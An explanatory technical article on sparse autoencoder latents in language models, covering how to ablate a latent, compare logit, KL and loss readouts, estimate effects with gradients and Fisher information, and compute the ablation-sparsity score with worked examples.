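# Measuring how localised a sparse autoencoder latent's effect is on a language model's predictions

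## Sparse autoencoder latents and why their effects might be localised

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into units, called latents, that a person can inspect one at a time. An SAE may have thousands or even millions of latents, but typically only a few dozen or a few hundred are active on any one piece of text. SAEs are a popular method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer what trained networks compute. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of them in language processing alone.

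Researchers usually describe a latent by the text that activates it. An active latent also changes the model's prediction of the next word, and this change may fall on a handful of candidate words or spread over thousands. To measure it, researchers remove the latent's contribution (ablation), run the rest of the model, and compare the predictions before and after. The effect is localised if most of the change falls on a few candidates.

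### From the residual stream to a prediction

A language model works with tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it takes little compute to run, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, a stack of layers that share a vector at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and in GPT-2 small it contains 768 numbers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update, then adds that update to it. Within a layer, the attention block carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and the MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. Because of attention, changing the vector at one token can alter predictions several tokens later.

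After the last layer the model normalises the vector (usually with RMSNorm, which rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as the outline of the architecture in *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) has it. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each vocabulary entry, and the multiplication gives each entry a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

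p(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(logit j)

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 2 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor and changes no probability, so a list of logit changes has no natural zero point. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) computed how much each latent raises or lowers each token's logit, then shifted the values so that the median token was at zero.

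A logit can therefore change without visibly changing the text. Raising one token's logit by 1 while the others stay fixed multiplies its odds by about 2.7. This takes a token from a 30% chance to about 54%, but the same increase takes a one-in-a-million token only to about 2.7 in a million, which is too small to notice.

### How an SAE takes the vector apart

The 768 numbers are hard to interpret individually because single coordinates and single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, which can work because few features are present at once.

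An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Write x for the residual stream vector at one token. In the standard version the encoder computes a list of activations z, one per latent, and the decoder uses them to build an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent. The rebuilt vector is the offset b plus the sum of the decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, and most activations are zero.

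An SAE that could use all its latents at once would easily reconstruct x, but the result would be no more readable than x itself, so the number of active latents (the L0) has to be kept low. The older method adds an L1 penalty to the training loss, making it the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus λ times the sum of the activations. This penalises the size of activations as well as their number, so it shrinks all of them towards zero. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, where the encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents this way on GPT-4. Later variants let the number of active latents vary from token to token. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns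 a threshold for each latent.

None of these versions reconstructs x perfectly, and the errors affect the model's predictions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with its reconstruction, which raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.) When Gao and colleagues substituted the 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the resulting language model was about as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

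The loss contains a term for reconstructing the vector x and a constraint on the activations, but no term for predicting the next token. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because effects that training doesn't use can serve as an independent check on whether a latent is something the model uses. Similarly, if the latents of an ordinary SAE have localised effects, it is not because they were trained to have them.

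### A latent for apostrophes

For example, Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent, number 556 in one of their dictionaries, that activates mostly on apostrophes. When its activation is high, the token is almost always an apostrophe, but it also activates weakly on other punctuation. It does not activate on every apostrophe, and there are separate latents for the one in "we'll" and the one in "don't".

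Ablating latent 556 lowered the logit of "s" more than that of any other token, as one would expect of a latent that the model uses to continue possessives and contractions such as "let's". The effect looks very narrow in the plot, which shows a short list of affected tokens.

However, the plot leaves out every logit that moved by less than 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues report that the ablation lowered about 12,000 logits, roughly a quarter of the model's vocabulary. One could defensibly say that the latent has one effect or twelve thousand, depending on how much weight the small changes get.

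Bricken and colleagues found much the same pattern in a latent for Arabic script in a one-layer transformer. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Most of the latent's estimated effects on the logits were close to zero. A much smaller group were large and positive, and these were for Arabic characters and the fragments from which the model assembles them. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text and slightly better at predicting a full stop.

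### Frequency, strength and localisation

People call latents "sparse" for more than one reason, and the reasons are easy to confuse. How often a latent is active, how strongly it changes the output, and how many predictions it changes are independent properties.

One can measure how often a latent is active by running the encoder over a lot of text and counting, without looking at the model's predictions. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, reports that the latents of a released SAE were active at a median of 103 token positions each in his test corpus. SAE training enforces this kind of sparsity, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the output. A latent that is active once in a million tokens could still change the whole predicted distribution on that one occasion. A latent can also affect predictions at positions where it isn't active. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder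 Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), 548 pairs of a latent and a task showed a non-negligible ablation effect, and in 213 of them the latent was active only at earlier positions in the prompt, never at the final one.

The strength of a latent's effect is the size of the change in the model's predictions. One measure, which Noël uses, is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after ablation. Another is the increase in the model's loss. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), set latents to zero or doubled them in a four-layer transformer and compared the increase in loss with that from other perturbations. He tentatively concluded that SAE directions have unusually high leverage over the output. A third measure is the change in the logit of one token that the latent should affect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse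 Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, measured this for latents that respond to a single vocabulary item. Ablating a latent for a number or digit lowered that token's logit by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.06 for content nouns. They did not measure the effect on other tokens, so these results don't show how localised the effect is.

The size of a latent's activation also doesn't show how strongly the latent affects the output. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that ordinary SAE training tends to neglect features with small activations but a large influence on the output.

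Localisation is about the shape of the change and ignores its size. An invented case may help. Suppose the vocabulary has six tokens, all equally likely, and consider what happens on ablating each of three latents:

| Latent | Change in the six logits | KL divergence | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 on one token, 0 on the rest | 0.33 | 1 |
| B | +0.5 on three tokens, −0.5 on three | 0.12 | 6 |
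| C | −0.03 on one token, 0 on the rest | 0.00006 | 1 |

Latents A and B move the logits by the same total amount, 3, but spread it in completely different ways. A and C are equally localised although C has almost no effect, so a latent can have a high localisation score and still hardly matter. The order by strength is A, B, C, while A and C tie for first on localisation and B comes last.

### The hypothesis of sparse effects

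The idea that latents should have narrow effects comes from a short note on an open problem, which Chris Olah, Adly Templeton, Trenton Bricken and Adam Jermyn of the AI company Anthropic published in April 2024 as part of the company's series of informal updates. They wrote that features seem to be both "representations" in relation to the input and "actions" in relation to the output. They thought that both should be sparse, and sketched a training loss to encourage this. The updates came with a request to treat their contents like remarks at a lab meeting, and the note gives no evidence that features really are sparse as actions.

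Two months later Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, turned the second half of this idea into a measurement. They cite the note and call the idea "one hypothesis", conditional on the model's own computations being sparse. Their score, ablation sparsity, estimates what fraction of the logits effectively change when a latent is ablated.

The two groups had slightly different aims. Their difference can be shown with a table for one position in a text, with a row for each active latent, a column for each possible next token, and cells giving the logit change from ablating that latent. Gao and colleagues ask whether a latent changes the logits of only a few tokens, which is a property of its row. The loss that Olah and colleagues sketched encourages few latents to contribute to a single output quantity, the model's loss on the token that actually came next, which is closer to a property of a column.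 One property can hold without the other. For example, three latents might account for everything the model predicts at some position while each of them shifts the logits of the entire vocabulary. The term "actions" is loose enough to cover both properties, but localisation in Gao and colleagues' sense refers to the one about rows.

It is not hard to see why a researcher would want the claim to be true. Bricken and colleagues list an interpretable downstream effect among the things that make a decomposition useful, and a person can take in a list of five tokens in a way that nobody can take in 12,000 small numbers. Narrow effects would also simplify circuits, the diagrams in which researchers trace how latents in one layer drive latents in the next. Cunningham and colleagues gave as their overarching goal a view of language models "under which causal dependencies are sparse". If every latent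 nudges every later latent a little, the diagram has an edge between every pair and explains nothing. (Few changed logits do not strictly imply few changed latents along the way, so this benefit needs its own evidence.)

Localisation also matters for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by turning latents up or down. Someone who switches off a latent to stop a model producing one kind of word wants other words unaffected, so a broad effect on the logits is a warning of side effects. But a latent that makes text more formal or switches the language should have a broad effect, changing the logits of thousands of tokens.

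The simplest reason to expect the hypothesis to fail in its strict form is geometric. If we ignore the later layers and the normalisation, the logit change for each token is the dot product of the removed vector with that token's unembedding vector. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 unembedding vectors, each with 768 dimensions. A non-zero vector can be exactly perpendicular to at most 767 linearly independent directions, so unless the unembedding vectors line up in some special way, removing a latent must change nearly every logit. Bricken and colleagues suspect a similar cause for the cluster of small weights around zero in their Arabic example, which they call weight interference. The model might do better if all those weights were zero, but superposition prevents this. Effects can therefore be sparse only in the sense of being mostly concentrated on a few tokens, and we need to measure how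 much of the total effect comes from the small changes.

In the first measurements, Gao and colleagues found that the effects of latents in their GPT-2 small SAEs were spread over 10–14% of the vocabulary, against 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream. The latents' effects are clearly more localised, which supports the hypothesis in relative terms, but they are still broad, since 10% of a 50,000-token vocabulary is 5,000 tokens.

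Some latents may also not promote a fixed set of tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, estimated output effects directly from the weights of Google's Gemma-2 models and, using hand-calibrated thresholds, found that only about a quarter of latents favoured a coherent cluster of tokens. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, distinguish latents tied to a fixed piece of information, such as a city's country, from latents that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. A copying latent has to favour whichever word the prompt supplies, so its effect could be narrow in each sentence but differ between sentences. Averaging its logit changes over many sentences would then make its effect look broad.

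## How to ablate one latent and record what changes

To ablate a latent, one takes the residual stream at a token where the latent is active, subtracts what the latent adds to it, and runs the rest of the model on the altered vector. The part to subtract is the latent's activation times its decoder direction, z_j d_j. For a single latent at a single position t, the steps are:

1. Run the model on a text. Save the residual stream vector x at the SAE's layer and position t, and the logits at position t and at a number of later positions.
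2. Apply the encoder to x and pick a latent j whose activation z_j is above zero.
3. Compute the edited vector x′ = x − z_j d_j.
4. Put x′ in place of x and run the remaining layers, with no other edits.
5. Subtract the saved logits from the new ones, for every vocabulary entry at every saved position.

The differences from step 5 make up the effect vector, which has about half a million entries for GPT-2 small and ten positions. A negative entry means that ablating the latent lowered that token's logit, so the latent had been raising it. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which flips every sign. The second run can reuse the first run's results for lower layers and for positions before t, where predictions cannot change because attention only carries information forward.

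The other latents must keep their recorded activations. In a TopK SAE, deleting a latent before the encoder selects the k largest would let in the next-largest latent, and one would measure the effect of replacing a latent instead of removing it. In the training recipe that Anthropic described in April 2024, decoder directions can have any length, so an activation of 2 with a direction of length 3 makes as large a contribution as an activation of 6 with a direction of length 1. The recipe also multiplies all the training vectors by a constant, so anyone using such an SAE has to divide z_j d_j by that constant before subtracting the result.

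### Which vector to edit

Many implementations run the SAE inside the model, set the latent to zero, decode, and pass the result to the next layer. The measured effect then depends on whether they add back the reconstruction error, ε = x − x̂. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) adds it back, giving (x̂ − z_j d_j) + ε = x − z_j d_j, which is equivalent to the algorithm above. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the error out and passes on x̂ − z_j d_j.

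If the ablation drops ε, comparing the edited run with the original model gives a distorted effect vector. The difference combines the latent's effect with that of the reconstruction error, which is the same whichever latent one ablates at that position. If the error disturbs thousands of logits, every latent will appear to disturb thousands of logits. The error can be large. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M left 1–15% of the variance unexplained, and removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model.

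One can avoid this by comparing the edited run with a run on the unedited reconstruction, so that both lack the reconstruction error ε. But the effect vector then describes the latent's effect in a somewhat worse model, where the latent may act differently because the later layers are nonlinear. Keeping the error seems the better default for measuring what a latent does in the original model.

### What to put in the latent's place

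The simplest ablation sets the latent's activation to zero. Mean ablation instead sets it to r, its average over some reference text, so the vector becomes x + (r − z_j) d_j. The reason for using the average is that a component's absence may be an unusual state that later layers never had to handle, whereas an average value is at least ordinary.

This worry is weaker for SAE latents than for neurons or attention heads, since a latent is at zero on most tokens. Suppose a latent is active on one token in a thousand, with an average activation of 5 when active. Its average over all text is 0.005, so on a typical active token mean ablation subtracts 4.995 and zero ablation subtracts 5. The difference matters more when the average is taken over a narrow set of text. If every prompt in a task mentions Turkey, a latent for Turkey might average 4, and mean ablation would subtract only 1 from an activation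 of 5. It would then measure the effect of the prompt's difference from the task average, and it would increase the latent on prompts where the activation is below that average.

Both edits lie along the same decoder direction, so for small edits the two effect vectors differ only by a scale factor (one fifth in the Turkey example). A localisation score ignores scale, so it should barely change. The choice of edit affects the measured strength more than the localisation, at least until the edits are large enough for the model's nonlinearities to matter.

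*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a third value, the constant that raises the model's average loss the least. This method identified the components involved in recalling facts better than earlier methods. That is evidence about which components matter, but it doesn't show how widely a latent's effects spread.

### One position or all of them

The algorithm ablates the latent at only one position. A latent for French text might be active on every token of a passage, so attention could still read it from the other tokens. Ablating it at every position comes closer to measuring what the model would do without the latent. The experiments in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* ablate at every position except the first.

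However, after an ablation at all positions, a logit change at the fiftieth token combines the edit at that token with edits from up to 49 earlier ones, and nothing in the result separates them. Marks and colleagues handle this differently depending on the text. When prompts follow a template, they treat the same latent at two positions as two separate units. When prompts have no common structure, they sum the effects over positions, which can hide a latent that raises an output at one token and lowers it at another. (The choice of positions also changes localisation scores, as a later section describes.)

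### Logits, probabilities, KL divergence and loss

There are several ways to compare the two runs. Write p for the probabilities before the ablation, q for those after it, and Δ for the logit changes:

| Readout | Formula | Numbers per position |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Δᵢ = new logit − old logit of token i | one per vocabulary entry |
| Probability difference | qᵢ − pᵢ | one per vocabulary entry |
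| KL divergence | sum over i of pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) | one |
| Change in loss | log p_y − log q_y, where y is the token that came next | one |

Showing directly whether an effect is localised requires a number for each token in the vocabulary. The usual choice is the logit difference, which is the change in each token's logit after ablation, but the softmax cancels any constant added to every logit. An ablation that only added a non-zero constant to every logit would therefore make all 50,000 entries of the effect vector non-zero without changing the model's predictions.

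The same redundancy can make a narrow effect look broad. Latent A in the invented example above lowered one of six logits by 3, so its effect vector was (−3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Adding 0.5 to every entry gives (−2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which describes the same change in the probabilities. Counting nonzero entries as affected tokens gives one for the first vector and six for the second. We therefore have to choose a zero point before counting, and the choice can affect localisation scores.

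Probability differences don't have this problem, but they have another. For small changes,

qᵢ − pᵢ ≈ pᵢ (Δᵢ − Δ̄)

where Δ̄ is the average logit change, weighted by the probabilities p. Each token's logit change counts in proportion to how likely the token already was. If five tokens share 99% of the probability, most of any small change will usually fall on those five, even if the ablation moved thousands of logits. The effect looks localised because the prediction was. Most of the 12,000 logits that fell when Cunningham and colleagues ablated their apostrophe latent would probably be invisible in a probability readout. Whether that is a defect depends on whether one cares about the model's likely output or about everything the latent does.

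KL divergence condenses the comparison into one number. Substituting the softmax into its definition gives

KL = log(sum over i of pᵢ exp(Δᵢ)) − Δ̄

and for small changes this is about half the variance of the logit changes, again with each token weighted by its probability. It is a good measure of strength, but a large shift in one token and small shifts in many can produce the same variance.

The change in loss depends on which token actually came next. In the latent A example, six tokens were equally likely before the ablation, which lowered one token's logit by 3. If that token comes next, the loss rises by 2.83. If any of the other five comes next, the loss falls by 0.17, because the ablation slightly raised that token's probability. The average over the six possibilities is 0.33, which is the KL divergence. Because the change in loss at a single token can be a misleading guide to a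 latent's strength, researchers average it over many tokens.

### Comparing an ablation with other edits of the same size

Any large enough edit to the residual stream will change the model's predictions, so we can learn about the latent only by comparing the effect of ablating it with the effect of an edit of the same length in another direction.

Jack Lindsey made this comparison for strength in the April 2024 Anthropic updates, by ablating and doubling latents. He trained his SAE on the residual stream after the third of the model's four layers, and for each latent he averaged the increase in loss over a sample of tokens on which the latent was active. Ablation and doubling move the vector equally far in opposite directions, so if the loss were linear in the activation, one edit would raise it by exactly as much as the other lowered it.

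Lindsey first compared these edits with random perturbations. He thought this was arguably a weak baseline, because activations probably vary much more in some directions than in others. SAE training pushes decoder directions towards those with high variation, while a random direction may consist largely of dimensions that have little effect on the model's output. Even a meaningless direction could therefore have a larger effect than a random one if activations vary a lot along it. He therefore added a stronger baseline and several more structured perturbations, each matched in size to the ablation. He used these comparisons to reach his tentative conclusion that SAE directions have high leverage.

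The baseline also mattered in later work. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* measured the KL divergence after perturbations in GPT-2 and compared it against an improved baseline. SAE reconstruction errors had looked pathologically damaging for their size in earlier comparisons, but they no longer did against the new baseline. The influence of a latent's direction also varied with the SAE it came from, and was greater for SAEs with a lower L0. Whether SAE directions appear to have high leverage therefore depends on the SAE and the baseline.

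Neither experiment tested localisation, since both reduced the output to one number per edit. To apply the same control to localisation, one can add a vector of the same length in another direction, compute its effect vector, and check whether that effect is broader than the latent's.

### The cost, and a gradient shortcut

Every ablation needs its own forward pass, so a complete survey takes one pass per active latent per token. With 50 active latents per token, a text of 1,000 tokens takes 50,000 passes, and a million-token corpus takes 50 million. Each pass runs only the layers above the SAE, and one can reduce the compute further by stopping after a few later positions and batching many ablations together. Even so, a complete survey often takes too much compute, and one has to sample latents and positions instead.

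Gradients offer a cheaper estimate. Choose a single output number m, such as the logit of "s". Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary training, gives the gradient ∇m, which describes how m responds to a tiny change in each coordinate of x. The estimated effect of zero ablation is then

change in m ≈ −z_j (d_j · ∇m)

Apart from the minus sign, this is the latent's attribution, its activation times the gradient of m with respect to that activation. One forward and one backward pass give ∇m at every position, and the estimates for all 50,000 combinations of latent and token then take only a dot product each. (There is a trap in the implementation. If the software computes ε as x − x̂ and differentiates through it, the latent's contributions to x̂ and to ε cancel and every gradient comes out as zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating ε as a constant.)

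Each backward pass estimates the latents' effects on only one output number. A full effect vector has 50,000 entries per position, and each would need its own backward pass. Forward-mode differentiation estimates all the logit changes from one latent in a single pass, but it needs one pass per latent, as many as ablation does. Gradients are therefore efficient for finding the latents that affect a chosen token, but not much help in finding all the tokens that a chosen latent affects.

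The estimate also assumes that m keeps changing at its initial rate until the activation reaches zero, which can be badly wrong. Suppose m is the probability of a token, initially 99.9%, and an ablation lowers that token's logit by 10 and leaves the others unchanged. The probability is nearly flat at that point, so the gradient gives an estimated fall of about 0.01. The actual fall is 0.96, to a probability of about 4%. Using the logit for m would remove this error, but attention, MLP blocks and normalisation introduce similar nonlinearities.

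The estimate is often accurate. Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on 30 inputs to Pythia-70M and found them close for most latents. The gradient estimates were too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where an edit has the most layers still to pass through. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient at ten points between the original activation and its replacement, gave much better results. This method takes several times as much compute, which was practical because the model was small.

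### What attribution can tell us about an intervention

Shu and colleagues call their version of this estimate GradSAE. It uses an existing SAE without retraining it. For each latent, the method multiplies activation by gradient at each input token and averages the products over the tokens. It then ranks the latents with positive averages.

Shu and colleagues tested the ranking on reading-comprehension questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero at every token reduced exact-match accuracy from 100% to 80%. When they ranked latents by average activation instead, removing the top one reduced accuracy only to 95%. Removing ten latents reduced accuracy to 51% with their ranking and 92% with the activation ranking. They pass on the reconstruction without adding back its error, but this can't account for much of the drop, because removing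 the lowest-ranked latent in the same way left accuracy at 100%.

This is good evidence that a large activation does not imply a large effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives a more general argument that covers any score computed only from activations and outputs on natural text, including correlations and linear regressions (probes). Suppose two coordinates of the activation are always equal in the data, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first coordinate finds a slope of 1, but editing that coordinate alone does not change the output. More text would never reveal the mistake, because the two coordinates differ only when someone intervenes. The gradient does reveal it, because one can compute a gradient in any direction, including directions in which the data never vary.

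The paper's experiments cover four model–SAE pairs and use the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. Among single-latent ablations with a non-zero effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probes used only the final token's activations, and many of the latents were active only earlier in the prompt.

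For example, given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent ranked first by a feature-importance score hardly changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as long. The gradient predicted both results. This was the only example that met a selection rule written after the main analysis, so it doesn't show how often a latent's rank and effect differ in this way.

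Attribution can be inaccurate for large edits. When the experiments moved the final token's vector along a latent's decoder direction by up to the latent's maximum observed activation, the gradient predicted the correct sign of the effect for nearly all latents. At five times that distance, the actual response per unit of edit differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. This matters more for steering, which often uses such large values, than for ablation, which can never remove more than the latent's maximum at any one position. Even when attribution predicts the ablation perfectly, it does not establish that a latent is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

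### Estimating the KL divergence

The gradient shortcut fails completely for KL divergence. With no edit the divergence is zero, which is also its minimum, so its gradient there is zero and the estimate for every latent would be zero. One needs the second-order term, and this is where Fisher information comes in. It is a matrix G that measures how fast the predicted distribution changes as one moves the activation in each direction. For a small edit δ,

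KL ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ

Ablating latent j gives δ = −z_j d_j. The formula is the "half the variance of the logit changes" rule from above, with the logit changes computed from the model's local derivatives.

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) ran 303 zero ablations on a TopK SAE at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, covering 57 latents in 18 groups of contexts. He compared the measured KL divergence with a Fisher estimate computed beforehand. The rank correlation was 0.997, so the two ranked the ablations in almost the same order. The size of the latent's activation alone gave a rank correlation of 0.896, so most of the ordering comes from how much activation the ablation removes, and the Fisher estimate accounts for most of the rest.

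A rank correlation doesn't show that the estimated values are right. In the invented six-token example, the estimate (half the variance) is 0.625 for latent A, 0.125 for B and 0.00006 for C, while the true divergences are 0.33, 0.12 and 0.00006. The estimates rank the latents correctly, but the one for A is nearly twice the true value. The estimate can also take a lot of compute, because it needs about one derivative pass per latent unless one computes G once and reuses it for every latent active at that position.

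Picozzi also tried to predict what fraction of an ablation's probability change fell on a selected token, which is much closer to localisation. Attribution predicted this fraction poorly, with a correlation of 0.506, but predicted the absolute size of the ablation's effect on the chosen output almost perfectly (0.987). Dividing the square of the estimated effect on that output by the Fisher estimate of the total change gave a ratio that correlated at 0.935 with the fraction and only 0.525 with the size. So a latent with a high attribution score for "s" probably affects "s" a lot, but the score is a poor guide to how much the latent affects other tokens. The ratio is a better guide, provided that one already knows which token to test.

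## Ablation sparsity: an effective number of affected tokens

Ablating one latent in GPT-2 small produces hundreds of thousands of logit changes, so comparing latents requires reducing each effect vector to a single number. Gao and colleagues use a score called ablation sparsity, which compares the sum of the changes with the sum of their squares and needs no threshold. Simply counting the entries that changed doesn't work, because nearly all of them change at least slightly. If only changes above a threshold are counted, such as the 0.1 in Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe plot, the result depends on the threshold, and any sufficiently weak latent looks narrow.

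### From logit differences to a score

Write V for the size of the vocabulary and T for the number of token positions at which one records the logits. For one latent at one token position, the calculation is:

1. Ablate the latent and record the V logit differences at each of T positions, which may be the ablated position or later ones.
2. At each position, find the median of the V differences and subtract it from all of them.
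3. Join the T lists into one vector v with V × T entries.
4. Compute N = (L1/L2)² = (sum of |vᵢ|)² / (sum of vᵢ²).
5. Divide N by V × T.

Gao and colleagues describe N as an "effective number of vocab tokens affected". Step 5 turns N into a fraction between 0 and 1, where a smaller fraction means a more localised effect.

Here is a case small enough to do by hand, with four tokens in the vocabulary and two positions:

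| Position | Logit differences | Median | After subtracting the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

The joined vector is (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The absolute values sum to 3 and the squares sum to 5, so N is 3²/5 = 1.8. Dividing N by the number of entries, 8, gives a score of 0.225. Two entries are non-zero, but N is slightly below 2 because one is twice as large as the other.

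### Why subtract the median

Subtracting the median removes any constant shift in the logits, which the softmax would cancel anyway. In the example above, skipping step 2 would give N = 81/15 = 5.4 instead of 1.8, because the constants 1 and 0.5 would count as effects on every token.

Subtracting the mean would also remove a constant, but it works less well when an effect is narrow. Latent A from the six-token example changed the logits by (−3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The median is 0, so subtracting it leaves the vector unchanged and N is 1. The mean is −0.5, and subtracting it gives (−2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), for which N is 25/7.5, or about 3.3. The one large change shifts the mean away from 0, the value for the other five tokens, but doesn't shift the median. With the median, the formula also gives the expected values for the other two latents in that example, 6 for B and 1 for C.

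The median logit change matches that of the unaffected tokens only while they are the majority. If an ablation raises 60% of the logits by 1 and leaves the rest alone, the median change is 1. After centring, the other 40% sit at −1, so the score is 40%. Raising 60% of the logits by 1 gives exactly the same probabilities as lowering the other 40% by 1, so there is no fact about which group the latent moved.

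### Why several positions

A latent can affect predictions several tokens later. Gao and colleagues describe one in GPT-2 small that is active on text within quotation marks, especially nested ones, and raises the logits of tokens that close the quotes. The closing mark could come at any of the next several positions, so measuring the latent's effect only at the ablated position could miss much of it. Another latent they describe is active on a token that breaks a repeated pattern, and raises the logits of future breaks and of the token that would continue the pattern right after the break.

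Because the lists are joined end to end, each entry of v represents one token at one position. If an ablation changes the logit of a closing quotation mark equally at five positions and does nothing else, N is 5, even though only one token in the vocabulary is affected. N is also 5 if the ablation equally changes five different tokens, one at each position. N is therefore an effective number of token–position pairs, and the label "vocab tokens affected" is accurate only when T is 1.

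However, joining the lists avoids the problem that averaging creates for copying latents, because a latent that raises a different word at each position changes only a few entries of the joined vector.

### What the formula does in simple cases

When all the nonzero changes have the same absolute value, N is the number of nonzero changes. If m entries have absolute value a and the rest are zero, the sum of absolute values is ma and the sum of squares is ma², so N = m²a² / ma² = m.

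When the sizes differ, N lies between 1 and the number of non-zero entries. It can't be below 1 because squaring the sum of absolute values gives the sum of squares plus products that are never negative. The upper limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the squared sum of m numbers is at most m times the sum of their squares.

The score doesn't depend on the overall size of the changes, because multiplying every change by c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c². Even a latent with almost no effect therefore gets a definite score. If an ablation changes the logits so little that most of the measured difference is rounding error, the score mainly reflects that error.

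One can also write the score with averages. Since V × T is the number of entries,

score = (mean of |vᵢ|)² / (mean of vᵢ²) = 1 / (1 + c²)

where c is now the standard deviation of the absolute changes divided by their mean. (The second step uses the fact that the mean of the squares equals the squared mean plus the variance.) The formula therefore measures how unequal the changes are. A score of 50% means that the standard deviation equals the mean, and a score of 10% means that it is three times the mean.

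This explains why an ablation that moves every logit doesn't score 100%. Suppose the changes follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The mean square is σ². The mean absolute value is twice the integral of x times the density over positive x, which works out to 2σ/√(2π), or σ√(2/π). Squaring this and dividing by σ² gives

score = 2/π ≈ 0.64

for a long vector. An effect with no structure at all should therefore score about 64%, provided that the changes look Gaussian. Other dense effects have different scores. Changes spread uniformly between −1 and 1 give 75%, and changes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, give 50%. All three involve the entire vocabulary.

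### A faint background can outweigh ten large changes

The next two examples are invented, and Gao and colleagues discuss neither of them. Both follow from the formula.

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Suppose an ablation moves ten of them by 5 logits at a single position and the other 50,247 by 0.05, about half of them up and half down. An increase of 5 logits multiplies a token's odds by about 148, while an increase of 0.05 multiplies them by about 1.05. Most people would call this effect narrow.

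The ten large changes contribute 50 to the sum of absolute values, and the background contributes 2,512. The large changes contribute 250 to the sum of squares, and the background contributes about 126. So N is 2,562² / 376, or about 17,500, and the score is 35%.

| Size of the change on the other 50,247 tokens | N | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.02% |
| 0.001 | 40 | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 1,197 | 2.4% |
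| 0.05 | 17,480 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 34,224 | 68% |

The ten large changes are the same in every row, but the score rises from almost zero to above the Gaussian value because the 50,000 tiny background changes add up to a large total. In the 0.05 row, the background accounts for 98% of the total absolute change. Counting that as "spread" is fair, and may be right for some applications. But that row's score of 35% would mislead someone who wants to know whether a person could summarise the latent's effect with a list of ten tokens.

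By the geometric argument given earlier, we should expect a background of small changes. The score may depend more on the level of that background relative to the main effect than on the number of tokens in the main effect.

### One number for two kinds of spread

As a second example, suppose an ablation changes every token in the vocabulary at one position, with Gaussian changes, and has no effect at the other 15 positions. Then 15/16 of the entries are zero, and the score is 0.64/16, or about 4%. The effect looks very localised, although the ablation changed every token at the one position it affected.

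A latent that moves 2,000 tokens by equal amounts at all 16 positions also scores 4%. The two latents are very different, and someone interested in which words a latent promotes would much prefer the second.

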